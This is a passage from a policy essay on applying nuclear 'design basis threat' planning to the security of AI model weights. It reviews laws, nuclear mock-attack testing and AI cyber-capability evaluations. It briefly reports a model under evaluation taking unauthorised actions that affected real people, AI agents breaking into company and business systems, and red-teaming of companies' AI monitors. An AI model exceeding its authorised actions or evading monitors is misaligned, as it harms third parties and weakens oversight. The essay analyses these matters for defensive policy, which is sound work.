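Signing the code is voluntary, and Meta declined, but the EU's AI Act, which the code helps companies follow, is binding. The Act requires adequate cybersecurity for the most powerful models and their physical infrastructure, and a company that doesn't sign the code has to show in some other way that it complies. The European Commission has only been able to fine these developers since August 2026, so there has been little time to learn how strictly it will judge their choice of adversary.

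### American laws and guidelines

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must explain how the developer secures unreleased weights against unauthorised changes or transfers by people inside or outside the company. It must also cover the risk that a model used internally evades oversight. The law doesn't specify how skilled any of these adversaries are, so the developer decides what skill level to assume. Zhang similarly describes government involvement in addressing AI misuse as mostly enforcing transparency and leaving the technical measures to companies.

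The law carries penalties of up to $1 million per violation, but it mainly holds companies to their own promises. A developer could exclude state attackers and still comply fully, as long as it described its actual practice. It would have to publish a justification within 30 days of any material change, so it couldn't revise its framework as quietly as Anthropic did in May 2025. But Anthropic keeps its legal compliance documents separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy, so breaking a promise in the policy would not necessarily break California law.

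New York's RAISE Act also leaves large developers to choose which attackers to plan for. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 called for reasonable protection against unauthorised access, including by "sophisticated actors", but didn't define the term. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after agreeing on amendments that brought it closer to California's law. It will bind large developers from January 2027.

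Congress has gone further for AI that the military buys. The defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026 requires the Department of Defense to develop a security framework for the AI it acquires and to write the requirements into its contracts. The framework has to address theft, tampering, supply chains and insiders. The department, not the supplier, decides how strong an attacker the supplier must defend against, which makes this the closest American arrangement to a DBT for AI. But it has the same weakness as RAND's second option: it reaches developers only through their contracts, so a company that didn't sell to the military could ignore it.

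The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes technical standards for the US government, is preparing more detailed guidance. Its *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* describes a planned series of overlays, which adapt the government's general catalogue of security controls to particular uses. The project had "AI" in its name until October 2026, when NIST changed it to follow an executive order replacing "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in government usage.

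One of the five planned overlays is for AI developers, and the project covers model weights. NIST describes the overlays as guidelines, so they don't bind private companies, although a regulator or a government contract could require them. By October NIST had issued a concept paper and an outline for a different overlay, on predictive AI. In its description of the project, NIST discusses the information to protect but doesn't name an adversary. A developer could use the finished overlay as a checklist, but someone would still have to work out whether its controls were enough to stop a criminal gang, a state or the developer's own model.

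## Testing the defence and revising the threat

The most direct way to test whether a site can stop the adversary described in its design basis threat is to stage a mock attack. The NRC has run mock attacks on American nuclear plants since 1991, and for much of that time the industry has disputed how to run them. No public rule requires AI developers to undergo similar tests, though outsiders have begun to test parts of their defences.

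### How a mock attack works

Each nuclear plant goes through a force-on-force inspection every three years. According to the NRC's *Report to Congress on the Security Inspection Program for Commercial Power Reactors*, inspectors first walk around the site, learn where the guards will take up positions, and play out attacks on a model of the plant. Then, with help from serving members of US Special Operations Command, they write attack scenarios that target the weaknesses they noticed.

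A mock adversary force carries out the scenarios. At a power plant, the attackers try to reach and pretend to destroy enough safety equipment to damage the reactor core or the spent fuel pool. At a fuel plant, they may also try to steal nuclear material. Participants carry weapons that fire only blanks and laser pulses, and wear sensors that register hits, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Power Plant Security and Vulnerabilities*, a 2014 briefing for Congress. A second group of guards protects the plant against real attacks during the exercise.

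Inspectors then rate the exercise "effective" if the guards carried out their approved plan successfully and "ineffective" if they did not. They rate it "marginal" if the guards stopped the attackers only after they had destroyed some but not all of the targets they needed to destroy. If something went badly wrong with the exercise itself, the inspectors rate it "indeterminate".

### From nearly half to a few

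By 1998 the NRC had tested security at 57 of the 68 plants then operating, and at 27 of those tested, the guards failed to stop the attackers from simulating a meltdown. *The NRC is Regulating Nuclear Security like it's September 10, 2001* (Lyman, 2026) points out that 47 percent of the tested plants failed even though their operators had strengthened security in preparation.

The NRC shut the programme down that summer. Its team leader, a former Navy SEAL named David Orrik, filed a formal dissent, and he and other staff went to the press, which forced the agency to bring the tests back. The industry then proposed running its own exercises while the NRC watched, which Orrik called "meaningless NRC rubber-stamping". According to Lyman, the NRC was about to agree when the September 11 attacks made weaker security politically unpopular. Lyman works for the Union of Concerned Scientists and was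 campaigning for stricter rules at the time, so this is one side's history of the dispute.

The NRC relaunched the programme in November 2004. It began visiting each plant every three years instead of every eight, and Congress wrote the three-year interval into law in 2005. The industry also had to form an adversary force of guards from many plants and train them to play the attackers.

In 2025, the NRC held 33 exercises at 18 sites. It rated 30 effective, one marginal and two ineffective, and cancelled three more because of bad weather and a lapse in government funding. From 2018 to 2025, it rated eight exercises ineffective, with no more than two in any year.

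The fall from 47 percent to 6 percent somewhat exaggerates the improvement, because the first figure is a share of plants and the second is a share of exercises. If the two failures in 2025 were at different sites, one site in nine failed. But the plants now face a stronger official adversary than they did in the 1990s, and even Lyman accepts that their performance has improved significantly. He estimates that five to ten percent of the plants tested still fail each year.

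All eight failures since 2018 led only to a "Green" finding, the NRC's term for very low security significance, even though in each case the plant had lost to the adversary it must be able to defeat. The NRC makes operators add temporary protection, usually before the inspectors leave, but a quick repair doesn't show that the weakness was minor.

The exercises also centre on an armed assault, but cybersecurity inspections produced 41 of the 61 security findings at power plants in 2025. The NRC expects cybersecurity findings to fall as operators get used to fairly new requirements, and it is moving the inspections from every two years to every three. If an AI regulator copied the American system, its best test would be of physical security, which matters less to AI developers than computer security.

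### Notice, artificial rules and secrecy

The guards know the several-hour window in which an attack will come, but not what form it will take. The exercise therefore shows how well they fight when they expect an attack. They are warned because a surprise attack on a plant full of armed guards could easily kill someone.

Guards have sometimes learned more about a test in advance than they should. GAO staff observed three inspections for their 2006 report and found that a lapse in keeping one scenario secret might have helped the guards perform better.

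Critics have also questioned the independence of the attackers. The industry chose Wackenhut, a company that guarded many of the plants, to manage the adversary force. GAO raised this concern with Congress in 2004 and noted that the Department of Energy had accused the company of cheating in earlier exercises. The NRC barred members of the force from attacking the plants where they worked, and reported in 2012 that the teams were credible and well trained. This addressed concerns about individual guards better than concerns about Wackenhut, which would still embarrass its customers if its attackers won too often.

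The NRC shares its critics' concern about the artificial conditions. Its *Recommendations for Revising the Security Baseline Inspection Program* (2026) says that simulations and time-outs can skew the results. NRC staff planned to stop staging certain tactics that are hard to simulate and do not give a "fair" engagement. Real attackers could still use those tactics, but a badly simulated attack gives a meaningless result, so the change is reasonable if inspectors check those routes in some other way, as the staff promised.

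The staff also planned to limit how many features of the DBT adversary a single scenario could use, through a scoring system that the industry was developing. They wanted scenarios to stay reasonable for a private security force. However, the commissioners had already limited the DBT to what a private force can reasonably defeat, so limiting the scenarios too would make the same allowance twice. A better argument for the limit is that no real group is likely to have every ability in the DBT. The staff conceded that people might think the exercises no longer tested the full DBT.

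The NRC's staff wanted two exercises at each inspection, because a single one can end quickly or test only a narrow line of attack. In *Staff Requirements* (2026), the commissioners kept it to one, alongside a separate inspection of an exercise that the operator runs. After the current three-year cycle, the NRC plans to switch to observing one operator-run exercise, which is close to what the industry wanted before 2001.

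Until then, operators can write the scenarios themselves. The NRC will choose the targets, the routes of attack and the adversary's abilities, and will have to approve the result. Jeremy Groom, a senior NRC official, told Nuclear News that this will make the scenarios more realistic because operators know their plants best. Operators' knowledge of their plants also includes which attacks they would probably lose to.

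The NRC is also dropping the "effective" and "ineffective" ratings. Groom said the ratings had made both sides concentrate on winning instead of learning. This is probably partly true, because a guard force that fears a bad mark has a reason to argue about the rules and hide its weaknesses. But failing an exercise will no longer count as a violation in itself, so an operator will have less to fear from running a weak defence.

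The public will also lose its only simple measure of how plants perform. The NRC already withholds the details of failures to avoid guiding attackers, and in 2009 a proposal to release more information about inspections failed when the commissioners split two to two. Such secrecy is harder to justify once the operator has fixed the weakness. The NRC staff noted that the annual report to Congress would need a new format, since the agency would no longer decide the outcome of each exercise. Nobody outside the agency could then tell whether the failure rate was rising.

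### The break-in at Y-12

The Y-12 complex in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, stores much of the highly enriched uranium for American nuclear weapons. The Department of Energy required it to be able to defeat a trained and heavily armed force. In the early hours of July 28, 2012, three peace activists, one of them an 82-year-old nun, cut through its fences with bolt cutters and walked up to the building that holds the uranium. They painted slogans on it, splashed it with blood and hammered on the wall.

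The activists set off alarms on the way in. The department's inspector general found that a security camera covering the area had been broken for about six months, and that guards inside the building heard the hammering and assumed it was maintenance work. The first officer to arrive did not treat the intruders as a serious threat.

The outer defences failed against people with almost none of the abilities in the DBT. The break-in isn't evidence that terrorists could have stolen the uranium, because the activists never got inside and would have met stronger barriers and more guards if they had tried.

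A stronger DBT would not have helped. Y-12 had a reputation as one of the most secure sites in the country, and its problems were a broken camera and guards who were used to false alarms. An announced exercise is unlikely to reveal either problem, because a site can repair its equipment beforehand and guards who expect an attack take every alarm seriously. When federal inspectors came to test the guards' knowledge a few weeks after the break-in, they found a copy of the test, with the answers, in a patrol vehicle.

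AI companies also need dull, frequent and unannounced checks. A company could buy excellent monitoring software and still miss a theft if its staff had learned to dismiss the alerts.

### Who has tested AI developers

Most public reviews of AI developers examine documents and arguments. METR's review of Anthropic's risk report, for example, did not involve attacking the company's systems. The reviews that placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3 may have been more thorough, but the public knows of them only through the *Financial Times*.

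Some outsiders do test defences directly. A team at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tries to defeat the monitors that leading companies use on their own models, and AISI published early lessons from this work in July 2026. Companies also run bug bounty programmes, which pay outside researchers for finding weaknesses. One such programme led to the best-known test of an AI company so far.

In October 2026, *The Washington Post* reported that Cathedral, a cybersecurity startup founded by former members of the Department of Government Efficiency, had used AI agents to get into Anthropic's business systems. Cathedral got in through flaws in commercial software that Anthropic used for administration and sales. Cathedral says the agents took less than 12 hours to find ways to reach meeting transcripts, salaries, job offers and internal messages (Yildirim, 2026, *Former DOGE Staffers' New Startup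 Claims It Hacked Anthropic*). Some of the messages discussed advanced AI models, according to a Chinese account of the same report (凤凰网, 2026, *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司称不到12小时攻破Anthropic内部系统*).

Anthropic confirmed the intrusion but said Cathedral had first spent several days failing to break into Anthropic's own software, and had then reached only a limited set of sales, personnel and IT systems. These held some business contacts and basic user account records. Anthropic's monitoring had flagged part of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and the company cut off access the same day. It found no sign that anyone else had used the flaws.

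Anthropic also accused Cathedral of exaggerating the danger to national security and of breaking the bounty programme's rules by not disclosing everything it had done. Cathedral replied that it had followed good research practice and kept its access to data to an absolute minimum.

Neither company is neutral, since Anthropic was defending its reputation and Cathedral gains customers when famous companies look vulnerable. One of Cathedral's founders was also reportedly involved in a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic. The most useful opinion comes from Alex Stamos, a security executive at another AI company, who read Cathedral's report at the *Post*'s request. According to 凤凰网, he thought the researchers had found a significant problem. He said that outside software causes trouble for companies everywhere, but that Anthropic could have managed it better.

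The intrusion provides little evidence about the safety of Anthropic's model weights. Anthropic said that Cathedral did not reach the weights or the source code, and nothing in the public accounts contradicts this. But there is no public evidence that Cathedral seriously tried to steal the weights, so Anthropic can't count this as a successful defence of them. A thief who wanted the weights would have to get from the business systems to much better protected ones, and nobody outside the two companies knows how hard that would be.

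The case is more worrying for research ideas, because employees discuss them in meetings and messages, which Cathedral says its agents could reach. Records of salaries and job offers could also help a foreign intelligence service decide whom to try to recruit.

The episode lacked most of what makes a force-on-force exercise informative. Nobody had specified how strong the attacker should be, what it had to reach, or what would count as a pass, so the two sides could agree on most of the facts and still draw opposite conclusions. A DBT would settle some of these questions in advance.

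### Who could run the tests

A developer's own staff know its systems best and can test them every week, but they have to report failures to the managers who made the security decisions. A hired security firm is more independent, although it may want to keep the customer, much as Wackenhut did. A startup looking for publicity has an incentive to exaggerate the failures it finds.

A government team would depend less on the company's money and could draw on secret knowledge of how foreign spies work. Mitch and colleagues included government-run attacks in the strictest of their options for regulating AI. AISI already has much of the technical skill, but developers take part in its tests voluntarily, and those with the most to hide will tend to refuse.

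Testers would also need limits, particularly if they used AI agents as the attackers. In 2026, a model that AISI was testing took unauthorised actions that affected real people and organisations, and AISI has since changed the security of its evaluations. Attackers in a nuclear exercise carry laser guns that cannot hurt anyone, but an AI agent testing a live network has real tools, and a mistake could damage the company or its customers.

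The team testing a company's defences would also learn how to steal from it. Nuclear regulators manage this risk with security clearances and restricted reports, and an AI regulator would need something similar. It could still publish how many tests it ran and how many the companies failed without naming the weak points, as the NRC has done for years.

### How long a revision takes

Tests show whether a defence can beat the adversary described in the design basis threat (DBT), but someone also has to check that real attackers still resemble that adversary. In 2006, GAO reported that the NRC had reviewed the terrorist threat twice a year but had revised its DBT only twice since the late 1970s. Most reviews may have found no reason for a change, so the small number of revisions isn't necessarily a failing.

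After September 11, a stronger DBT took years to reach the plants. The NRC revised the DBT 19 months after the attacks and gave operators until October 29, 2004, to put new security plans into effect. By November 2005, it had tested only about a third of the plants against the new adversary.

A proposed change to the DBT can also fail for reasons unrelated to what terrorists can do. In January 2009, according to news reports cited by the Congressional Research Service, NRC staff wanted to add to the attackers' abilities in the restricted part of the DBT. The commissioners split two to two, with one seat vacant, so the proposal failed.

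The Department of Energy changed the DBT for its nuclear weapons sites four times between 2003 and 2008, while still holding the sites to the 2003 version. A site could therefore pass its inspections by preparing for a threat that the department had since revised.

There was a case for holding the sites to the older version of the design basis threat. A site needs time to design defences, get money from Congress, build barriers and train guards, and failing it for not meeting a newly issued standard would be unfair. But as the delay lengthened, a passing grade became weaker evidence that a site was secure against the attackers officials were worried about.

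Frequent changes also make it harder to plan. A site that builds for the current DBT may have to tear out new barriers when the next one arrives, while a site that waits for the DBT to settle stays exposed and has a defensible reason not to spend the money. Revising a DBT more often therefore helps little unless sites can keep up, so the department needed either to make fewer revisions or to find a faster way to carry them out.

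### How quickly AI attackers are improving

With AI, attackers' abilities may change much faster than those of terrorist groups ever did. AISI tests how well models can carry out cyberattacks on cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks that a model has to break into. One range, The Last Ones, simulates a company network that takes 32 steps to take over. In April 2026, AISI found that Claude Mythos Preview had become the first model to finish it, succeeding in three of ten attempts. The next best model completed half of the steps on average.

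OpenAI's GPT-5.5 soon became the second model to complete one of these simulated attacks from start to finish, AISI reported.

The ranges lack several features of well-defended networks, as AISI points out, and their design affects what these results mean for a real company.

| Condition | How it affects the result |
|---|---|
| The network contained weaknesses arranged into a chain | A way through existed, which may not be true of a real company |
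| The models worked without human help | The result doesn't depend on a skilled operator |
| The attack began at the point of initial network access | The test measures what an intruder can do after reaching the network |
| There were no active defenders | Nobody was there to notice the attack and shut it down |
| There were no defensive tools and no penalties for setting off alerts | A noisy attack cost the model nothing |

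The lack of human help makes the results more impressive, but the other conditions make them a poor guide to how often such an attack would succeed against an alert company. Defenders could also use the same models to find and fix weaknesses first.

Other tests show rapid progress with clearer limits. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports on attacks against real software and hardware. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 39 percent of the hard challenges, up from 17 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, but neither model solved any in the top category, "Elite". Before releasing Astra, OpenAI said it could not rule out that the model had reached its "Critical" threshold, which a model reaches if, for example, it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a general goal. OpenAI called these evaluations preliminary and was still testing the model.

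AI agents have also carried out attacks outside the laboratory. Yildirim writes that a Chinese-speaking hacker reportedly used AI agents, running on DeepSeek's models and Anthropic's Claude Code, to break into more than 100 business websites in several weeks. Most of those sites were presumably much easier targets than a leading AI developer. The hacker had to attack more than 1,200 sites to breach that many, but a low success rate matters little when each attempt costs almost nothing.

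### When skill becomes cheap

RAND's operational capacities measure an attack by its people, time and money. This works when skill is scarce, because an attacker who wants more of it has to hire more experts. If a model can supply the skill, team size and budget are a much poorer guide to what the attacker can do.

The weakest attacker in RAND's categories, OC1, is an amateur with several days and up to $1,000. Mythos Preview completed a 32-step attack on AISI's simulated network on its own, so an amateur with such a model could attempt something well beyond their own skill. This doesn't show that amateurs can now break into hardened companies, because the simulated network had no defenders and developers try to make their models refuse such requests.

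How long these obstacles will last is uncertain. A developer can refuse dangerous requests and cut off a customer, but it can do neither with a model that anyone can download. AISI found that two leading open models matched the cyber abilities of closed models released four to seven months earlier, compared with a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. But AISI cautions that this finding does not show whether open models will repeat the recent jumps in ability, which began with Mythos Preview. A state that stole a closed model would have its abilities without waiting for open models to catch up.

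Some advantages of the strongest attackers remain hard to acquire. An AI model can't give a criminal gang the legal protection of a government, the power to intercept communications, or access to equipment that spies tampered with years ago, and it can't physically enter a building. A small group may therefore soon match a state at breaking into computers but be no better than before at anything else. Such a group is hard to place on RAND's single scale.

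The label on a defence can also become misleading even if the defence doesn't change. A company that could stop a gang with a $1 million budget in 2024 may not be able to stop one with the same budget in 2027, although both gangs belong in OC3. Officials who wrote that budget into a DBT would have let the adversary it describes grow stronger without deciding to.

Growth in AI cyber capability is hard to predict even a short way ahead. AISI measures the length of the cybersecurity tasks a model can complete on its own, based on how long a human expert would need. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, and newer models then exceeded that trend too. Over two years, the first estimate implies an eightfold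 increase and the second roughly a 34-fold one. Officials still choosing a site for a building would have had to raise their two-year forecast about fourfold within those three months.

Secure facilities take much longer than that to build. RAND estimated that the critical SL5 measures would take about five years. A company that needs to withstand the attackers of 2029 therefore has to start building before anyone can describe their capabilities well.

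The delay weakens some defences less than others. Thick walls, a separate network and a hardware limit on outgoing data remain useful as hacking gets easier. How well software, access permissions and monitoring work depends more on the attacker's skill, but a company can change them in days or weeks. A regulator could therefore set the requirements for buildings years ahead and revise those for software several times a year.

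Even the fast part would have to be much faster than the nuclear version. The NRC took 19 months to strengthen the DBT after September 11. At the rate AISI estimated in February 2026, the tasks that AI attackers can complete would become about 16 times longer in that time.

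## Objections to a fixed reference adversary, and the alternatives

If attackers improve faster than sites can build defences, a DBT may be out of date before a site meets it. Nuclear security specialists have argued for decades about this and other objections to planning around a fixed adversary. No AI developer appears to have a DBT, but some writers on AI security have raised similar problems.

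### Planning for the last attack

Officials base a DBT partly on past attacks, so a new kind of attack can surprise them. According to GAO's *Nuclear Security*, September 11 made the Department of Energy's DBT obsolete, and the department took almost two years to issue a new one. The NRC's older DBT assumed very few attackers. Kirkham and Kuperman explain that intelligence agencies had generally expected to detect any conspiracy of more than a few people, but they failed to detect the 19 hijackers.

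Bunn, Roth and Tobey, in *Protecting Nuclear Materials and Facilities Against the Full Spectrum of Plausible Threats*, accept that past attacks are only a starting point. The size of earlier groups may only show how many people the attackers thought they needed, and future attackers could bring more. Part of the remedy is to study a wider range of crimes. A regulator who studied only attacks on Swedish nuclear sites would have missed the 2009 robbery of a cash depot in Västberga, Sweden. A gang landed a helicopter on the depot's roof, smashed through a ceiling window, blew open the vault and flew away with the money. They had scattered metal spikes on the road to delay police cars and left a fake bomb at the police heliport. Much of the gang had travelled from Serbia.

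Bunn and colleagues also want governments to use red teams, groups that think like the adversary, to judge whether tactics missing from the DBT are credible.

The objection is serious for AI because, as RAND warned, the strongest states' attacks rarely become public. A DBT that used experts' judgment of unprecedented attacks, as RAND's scores do, would depend less on past attacks but would be harder for outsiders to check.

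### The attacker who goes further

An attacker who learns or guesses what a site has prepared for can bring slightly more. Kirkham and Kuperman cite critics who complain that a DBT treats terrorists as fairly predictable, when in fact they adapt to the defences they know about. Strengthening a site against one kind of attack may simply lead attackers to choose another.

*Assured Security by Design* (2007), from the US nuclear weapons laboratory Sandia, contains the best reply. It proposed that guards and barriers should defeat anyone up to the DBT, while intelligence agencies look for anyone gathering the people, equipment and information to exceed it. A larger plot has more members who might talk and more purchases that someone might notice, so the DBT marks the point at which planning an attack becomes hard to hide.

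This depends on the government doing its part. Bunn and colleagues observe that American operators undergo inspections and mock attacks, but that the state's ability to handle threats beyond the DBT is "rarely if ever" tested. Kirkham and Kuperman cite a watchdog group's estimate, based on Energy Department timelines, that a police SWAT team would need one and a half to two hours to respond fully. The Union of Concerned Scientists thought trained attackers inside a reactor site could do enough damage to cause a meltdown within minutes.

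Bunn and colleagues face a version of this objection because they propose that every country with bomb material publicly promise to defend against a minimum threat. They reply that countries could describe the minimum in general terms and protect many sites well beyond it, and that in the most dangerous cases the attackers would have an insider, who could tell them far more than any published DBT.

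Sandia's reply is less reassuring for AI. A terrorist group has to assemble what it needs for an attack, and an intelligence agency may notice it doing so. The strongest states already have the staff, tools and access they would need to attack an AI company, so there may be nothing unusual for an agency to notice.

### No measure of the remaining risk

A site that meets its DBT can still be successfully attacked, and the DBT doesn't show how likely that is. Kirkham and Kuperman trace this limitation to the method's origins. The NRC modelled the DBT on the "design basis accident", the accident that a reactor must withstand. Reactor engineers later found that they had concentrated on one rare, severe accident and neglected milder ones that were more likely. They began estimating the probability of many accidents, a method called probabilistic risk assessment, while security planners kept the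 single reference case.

Analysts do calculate one probability, the chance that a site would defeat the DBT adversary's best plan. Durán, Wyss and colleagues, in *Risk-Informed Management of Enterprise Security*, show why this is a poor guide to spending. Suppose a site almost always defeats eight attackers and almost always loses to ten. Against a DBT of five attackers, it scores close to 100 percent, and improvements that would let it defeat twelve barely change the score. If officials raise the DBT to ten, the score falls to nearly zero, although the site is as strong as before. The score changes much only when the DBT is close to the largest force the site can defeat, so a manager with several sites can't use it to decide where more money would help most.

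The obvious alternative is to estimate the probability of an attack, as engineers do for accidents. In reactor safety, they multiply three numbers:

risk = frequency of the initial failure × chance that it causes harm × severity of the harm

The security version of probabilistic risk assessment replaces the initial failure with an attack. Norman Rasmussen, who led the study that established the method for reactors in the 1970s, examined a proposal to extend it to security and concluded that it would not work. Unlike a pipe failure, an attack is directed at a target chosen because the damage would be severe and the attack seems likely to succeed. The probability of an attack therefore depends on the other two numbers in the calculation, its chance of success and the damage it would cause.

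Wyss (2022), in *Risk Informed Management of Enterprise Security*, lists what an estimate of the probability of an attack would have to account for. A group must exist, want the result, find a weakness, acquire the weapons and skills, accept the likely losses, and decide that this is its best opportunity anywhere. A political crisis or better security at another site could suddenly change the probability. For rare, extreme attacks, the uncertainty can span several orders of magnitude, which makes the estimate too imprecise to help someone choose between a new fence and more guards.

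The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, reached a similar conclusion about nuclear weapons sites. Congress had ordered a study to advise the Department of Energy on improving its DBT approach. The resulting report, the National Research Council's *Understanding and Managing Risk in Security Systems* (2011), advised against using probabilistic risk assessment "at this time" to design the sites' security. It found no comprehensive analytical basis for predicting what a creative adversary would try or how likely each attempt was to succeed.

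The committee still wanted the department to borrow some of the method's tools, such as systematic analysis of how security measures depend on one another. It also found that the department coordinated poorly with outside organisations that would help respond to an attack, and that it planned for too narrow a range of attacks. It recommended considering more varied adversaries and tracking what information about each site an attacker could obtain. It added that no calculation could settle how much risk to accept or how much to spend, because those decisions belong to the government.

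The lack of a probability is therefore a real weakness of a DBT, but the usual remedy of estimating one may be worse. When a regulator openly chooses an adversary, others can dispute that judgment, whereas a precise-looking probability of attack could hide it.

### Ranking attacks by difficulty

Durán and colleagues offer a way to compare risks without predicting attacks. A conventional risk analysis lists possible scenarios with the probability and consequences of each, but their method replaces the probability with the difficulty of succeeding in the attack. Wyss's version considers how many people an attack would need, their training, the rarity of their tools, what help they would need from insiders, and how precisely they would have to coordinate.

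A manager then starts with the attacks that are both easy and highly damaging. Making a moderately difficult attack harder may achieve nothing if an easier one would do more damage. The difficulty of an attack also changes more slowly than an attacker's intentions, so an analysis based on difficulty stays useful for longer.

The main problem is measuring difficulty. Durán and colleagues admit that it is hard to compare, say, an attack by a large armed group with one that needs a single well-placed insider. The method also still needs a reference adversary. Wyss has managers ask whether the easiest attacks are difficult enough to deter "the adversaries we are concerned about", and someone has to decide who those adversaries are. The method would work better as a supplement to a DBT than as a replacement.

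AI researchers have started to measure some defences by how long they would delay a thief. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) proposes a scheme to lengthen the time a thief would need to copy a model covertly, from minutes or hours to days or years. A company could use such a figure to compare defences without guessing how many thieves would try. But the figure could soon be out of date as better AI models make difficult attacks easier.

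### Complacency and secrecy

Meeting a written standard can become a substitute for paying attention. In 2010, more than eight years after September 11, the trade journal *Nuclear Engineering International* described this problem at American nuclear plants. Guards' morale suffers because they spend their careers waiting for an assault that will probably never come, and owners find it easier to put off expensive improvements when the public isn't demanding them.

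Staff can also follow every rule without knowing what they are guarding against. A Russian court case revealed in 2003 that a businessman had been offering $750,000, about a century's pay for an average Russian at the time, for stolen weapon-grade plutonium. Two people from the closed nuclear city of Sarov had promised to steal it for him, but they turned out to be swindlers. Bunn and colleagues have rarely met a Russian nuclear security manager who had heard of the case.

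Realistic testing is the strongest answer. Embarrassing failures in American tests have repeatedly persuaded senior officials to pay for improvements they might otherwise have dismissed as a security manager's wish list. Bunn and colleagues want red teams to include people with a hacker's creativity, who should be rewarded for finding weaknesses and protected from angry coworkers. They note that such teams are already common in cybersecurity but less so in nuclear security. AI companies should therefore find them easier to adopt, although the tests won't help much if companies ignore the results.

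A related proposal is to improve "security culture", meaning the habits and attitudes that lead staff to take threats seriously, follow procedures and report anything odd. Kirkham and Kuperman support it but note that even its advocates see it as an addition to physical security. The broken camera and ignored alarms at Y-12 show why it matters. But a capable attacker would still defeat an alert workforce with weak barriers, and engineers can't use security culture to decide how thick a wall should be.

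Secrecy makes complacency harder to detect, because outsiders can't judge whether the DBT is strong enough or whether sites meet it. Even the National Academies committee, whose study was meant to improve the system, published its recommendations but withheld the findings behind them, so the public couldn't check its reasoning.

Bunn and colleagues suggest that countries could reassure one another without exchanging their DBTs. They could disclose the general range of threats they cover, how they test their sites, how many sites pass, and whether they fix the weaknesses they find. Foreign experts could also review some of the security arrangements. An AI regulator could do the same, and could probably publish a broad description of the adversary. Secrecy is therefore a weaker objection to a DBT for AI than to the way the United States has run its nuclear DBT.

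### Levels that a site can afford

In *Why there is a need to revise the Design Basis Threat concept*, Kondratov and Steinhausler (2006) objected that many countries could not pay for defences against attackers like those of September 11. In practice, such countries were reducing the official threat until it fitted their budgets. Kondratov and Steinhausler proposed doing this openly, with three levels of protection.

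| Level | Adversary a country would defend against |
|---|---|
| Minimum | Only the most probable threat, with an international body setting the requirement |
| Intermediate | As strong an adversary as the country can afford to defend against, a principle they call "As High As Reasonably Achievable" |
| Optimum | The strongest credible attacker who doesn't work for a state, taken from a comprehensive DBT that outsiders have reviewed |

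If a private operator couldn't afford the chosen level of protection, the government would make up the difference. This is more honest than pretending the threat is weaker because money is short. But Kirkham and Kuperman point out that terrorists could use stolen bomb material anywhere, so other countries have little reason to accept poor protection in any one country. Attackers could also use the published levels to identify the weakest sites.

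RAND's security levels depend on the strength of the attacker, while Kondratov and Steinhausler's similar-looking levels depend largely on what a country can afford. RAND also leaves the choice of level to others and calls its framework for algorithmic insights "descriptive rather than prescriptive".

Companies still weigh the burden of security when they choose a level. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) reproduces Google DeepMind's reasoning. The company accepts that leaking a model that gave serious help with weapons could be highly damaging, but it recommends only SL2, because society might adapt and stricter security would slow innovation too much. For a model that could automate AI research, it recommends SL4 but emphasises that the whole field must adopt it. The objection about bomb material applies here too, since a thief could run stolen weights anywhere,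 and the harm would not depend on how much security the developer could afford.

Bunn and colleagues propose a better use of levels. Every country would protect its most dangerous nuclear sites against a minimum threat, which would include a modest group of trained, well-armed outsiders who could split into teams, a well-placed insider, outsiders and insider working together, and cyberattacks that help them. Countries facing worse threats would add to this. No country could use cost as a reason to go below the minimum, so the levels would not become an excuse for weak protection.

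Experts would probably agree much more easily on a minimum for AI than on a maximum, since those RAND consulted were so divided about the strongest attackers and what it would take to stop them. Even the people drafting SL5 are unsure about some of its main defences, and Thiergart and colleagues invite evidence that would change their requirements.

This disagreement is a serious problem for anyone who wants to certify that a company has reached SL5. It is a smaller problem for a DBT, because a regulator can describe the strongest attacker's people, money and time without knowing for certain which defences would be enough. But the regulator would have to admit that passing the test did not prove the company could stop that attacker.

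### What game theory would require

Game theory treats security as a contest in which each side responds to the other. The defender divides a limited budget among targets. The attacker then looks for the target with the highest expected payoff, which depends on the chance of success, the consequences, and how much the attacker values them.

Suppose an attacker values wrecking a reactor at 100 points and wrecking a port at 40. If an attack on the reactor has a 10 percent chance of success and an attack on the port has a 50 percent chance, the expected payoffs are 10 and 20. The attacker chooses the port, despite valuing the reactor more. The defender should therefore spend on protecting the port until the chance of success there falls to 25 percent, when both targets have an expected payoff of 10. In general, the defender tries to make the attacker's best option as poor as possible. A very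 dangerous site may therefore already have enough protection.

This approach deals directly with attackers who adapt, which a DBT does not. But it needs estimates of all three factors for every important target and every likely adversary. Kirkham and Kuperman consider the last factor the hardest to estimate, because it is entirely subjective. Officials would have to know how much a particular group would rather attack a reactor than a port.

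The simplest models also assume that attackers know how well each target is protected. Al-Qaeda considered attacking a reactor with an aircraft in its original plan for September 11, but rejected the idea because it wrongly believed the airspace was restricted and the plane would be shot down. A model that assumed perfect information would have predicted this decision incorrectly. Analysts can allow for ignorance and mistakes, but the resulting advice loses some of the precision that was the method's main attraction.

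The practical obstacles are just as large. Someone would have to coordinate spending on nuclear sites with spending on every other target a terrorist might choose. Officials would also have to leave a site exposed to a group that could attack it because they estimated that the group would prefer another target, and few would want to defend that decision after an attack. Wyss adds that the mathematics works poorly when many adversaries are choosing among many targets. Kirkham and Kuperman conclude that each criticism of DBTs has some merit but that it isn't obvious the alternatives would use money more efficiently.

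For AI, RAND's scores roughly estimate whether particular attacks would work against an average technology company. They don't measure how much a foreign government wants a particular model. Brundage suggests asking whether stealing the weights would cost much more than recreating the model, a simpler test that needs less information. He thinks nuclear weapons already pass a similar test, since a country that wants one would do better to build one than to try to steal one.

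Brundage's test is useful against a rich state that could train a comparable model, but less useful against a criminal group that could never afford to train one, because theft may be the group's only option. A DBT would still have to specify the weakest attacker for whom theft was worthwhile.

### Whether strict security would slow safety research

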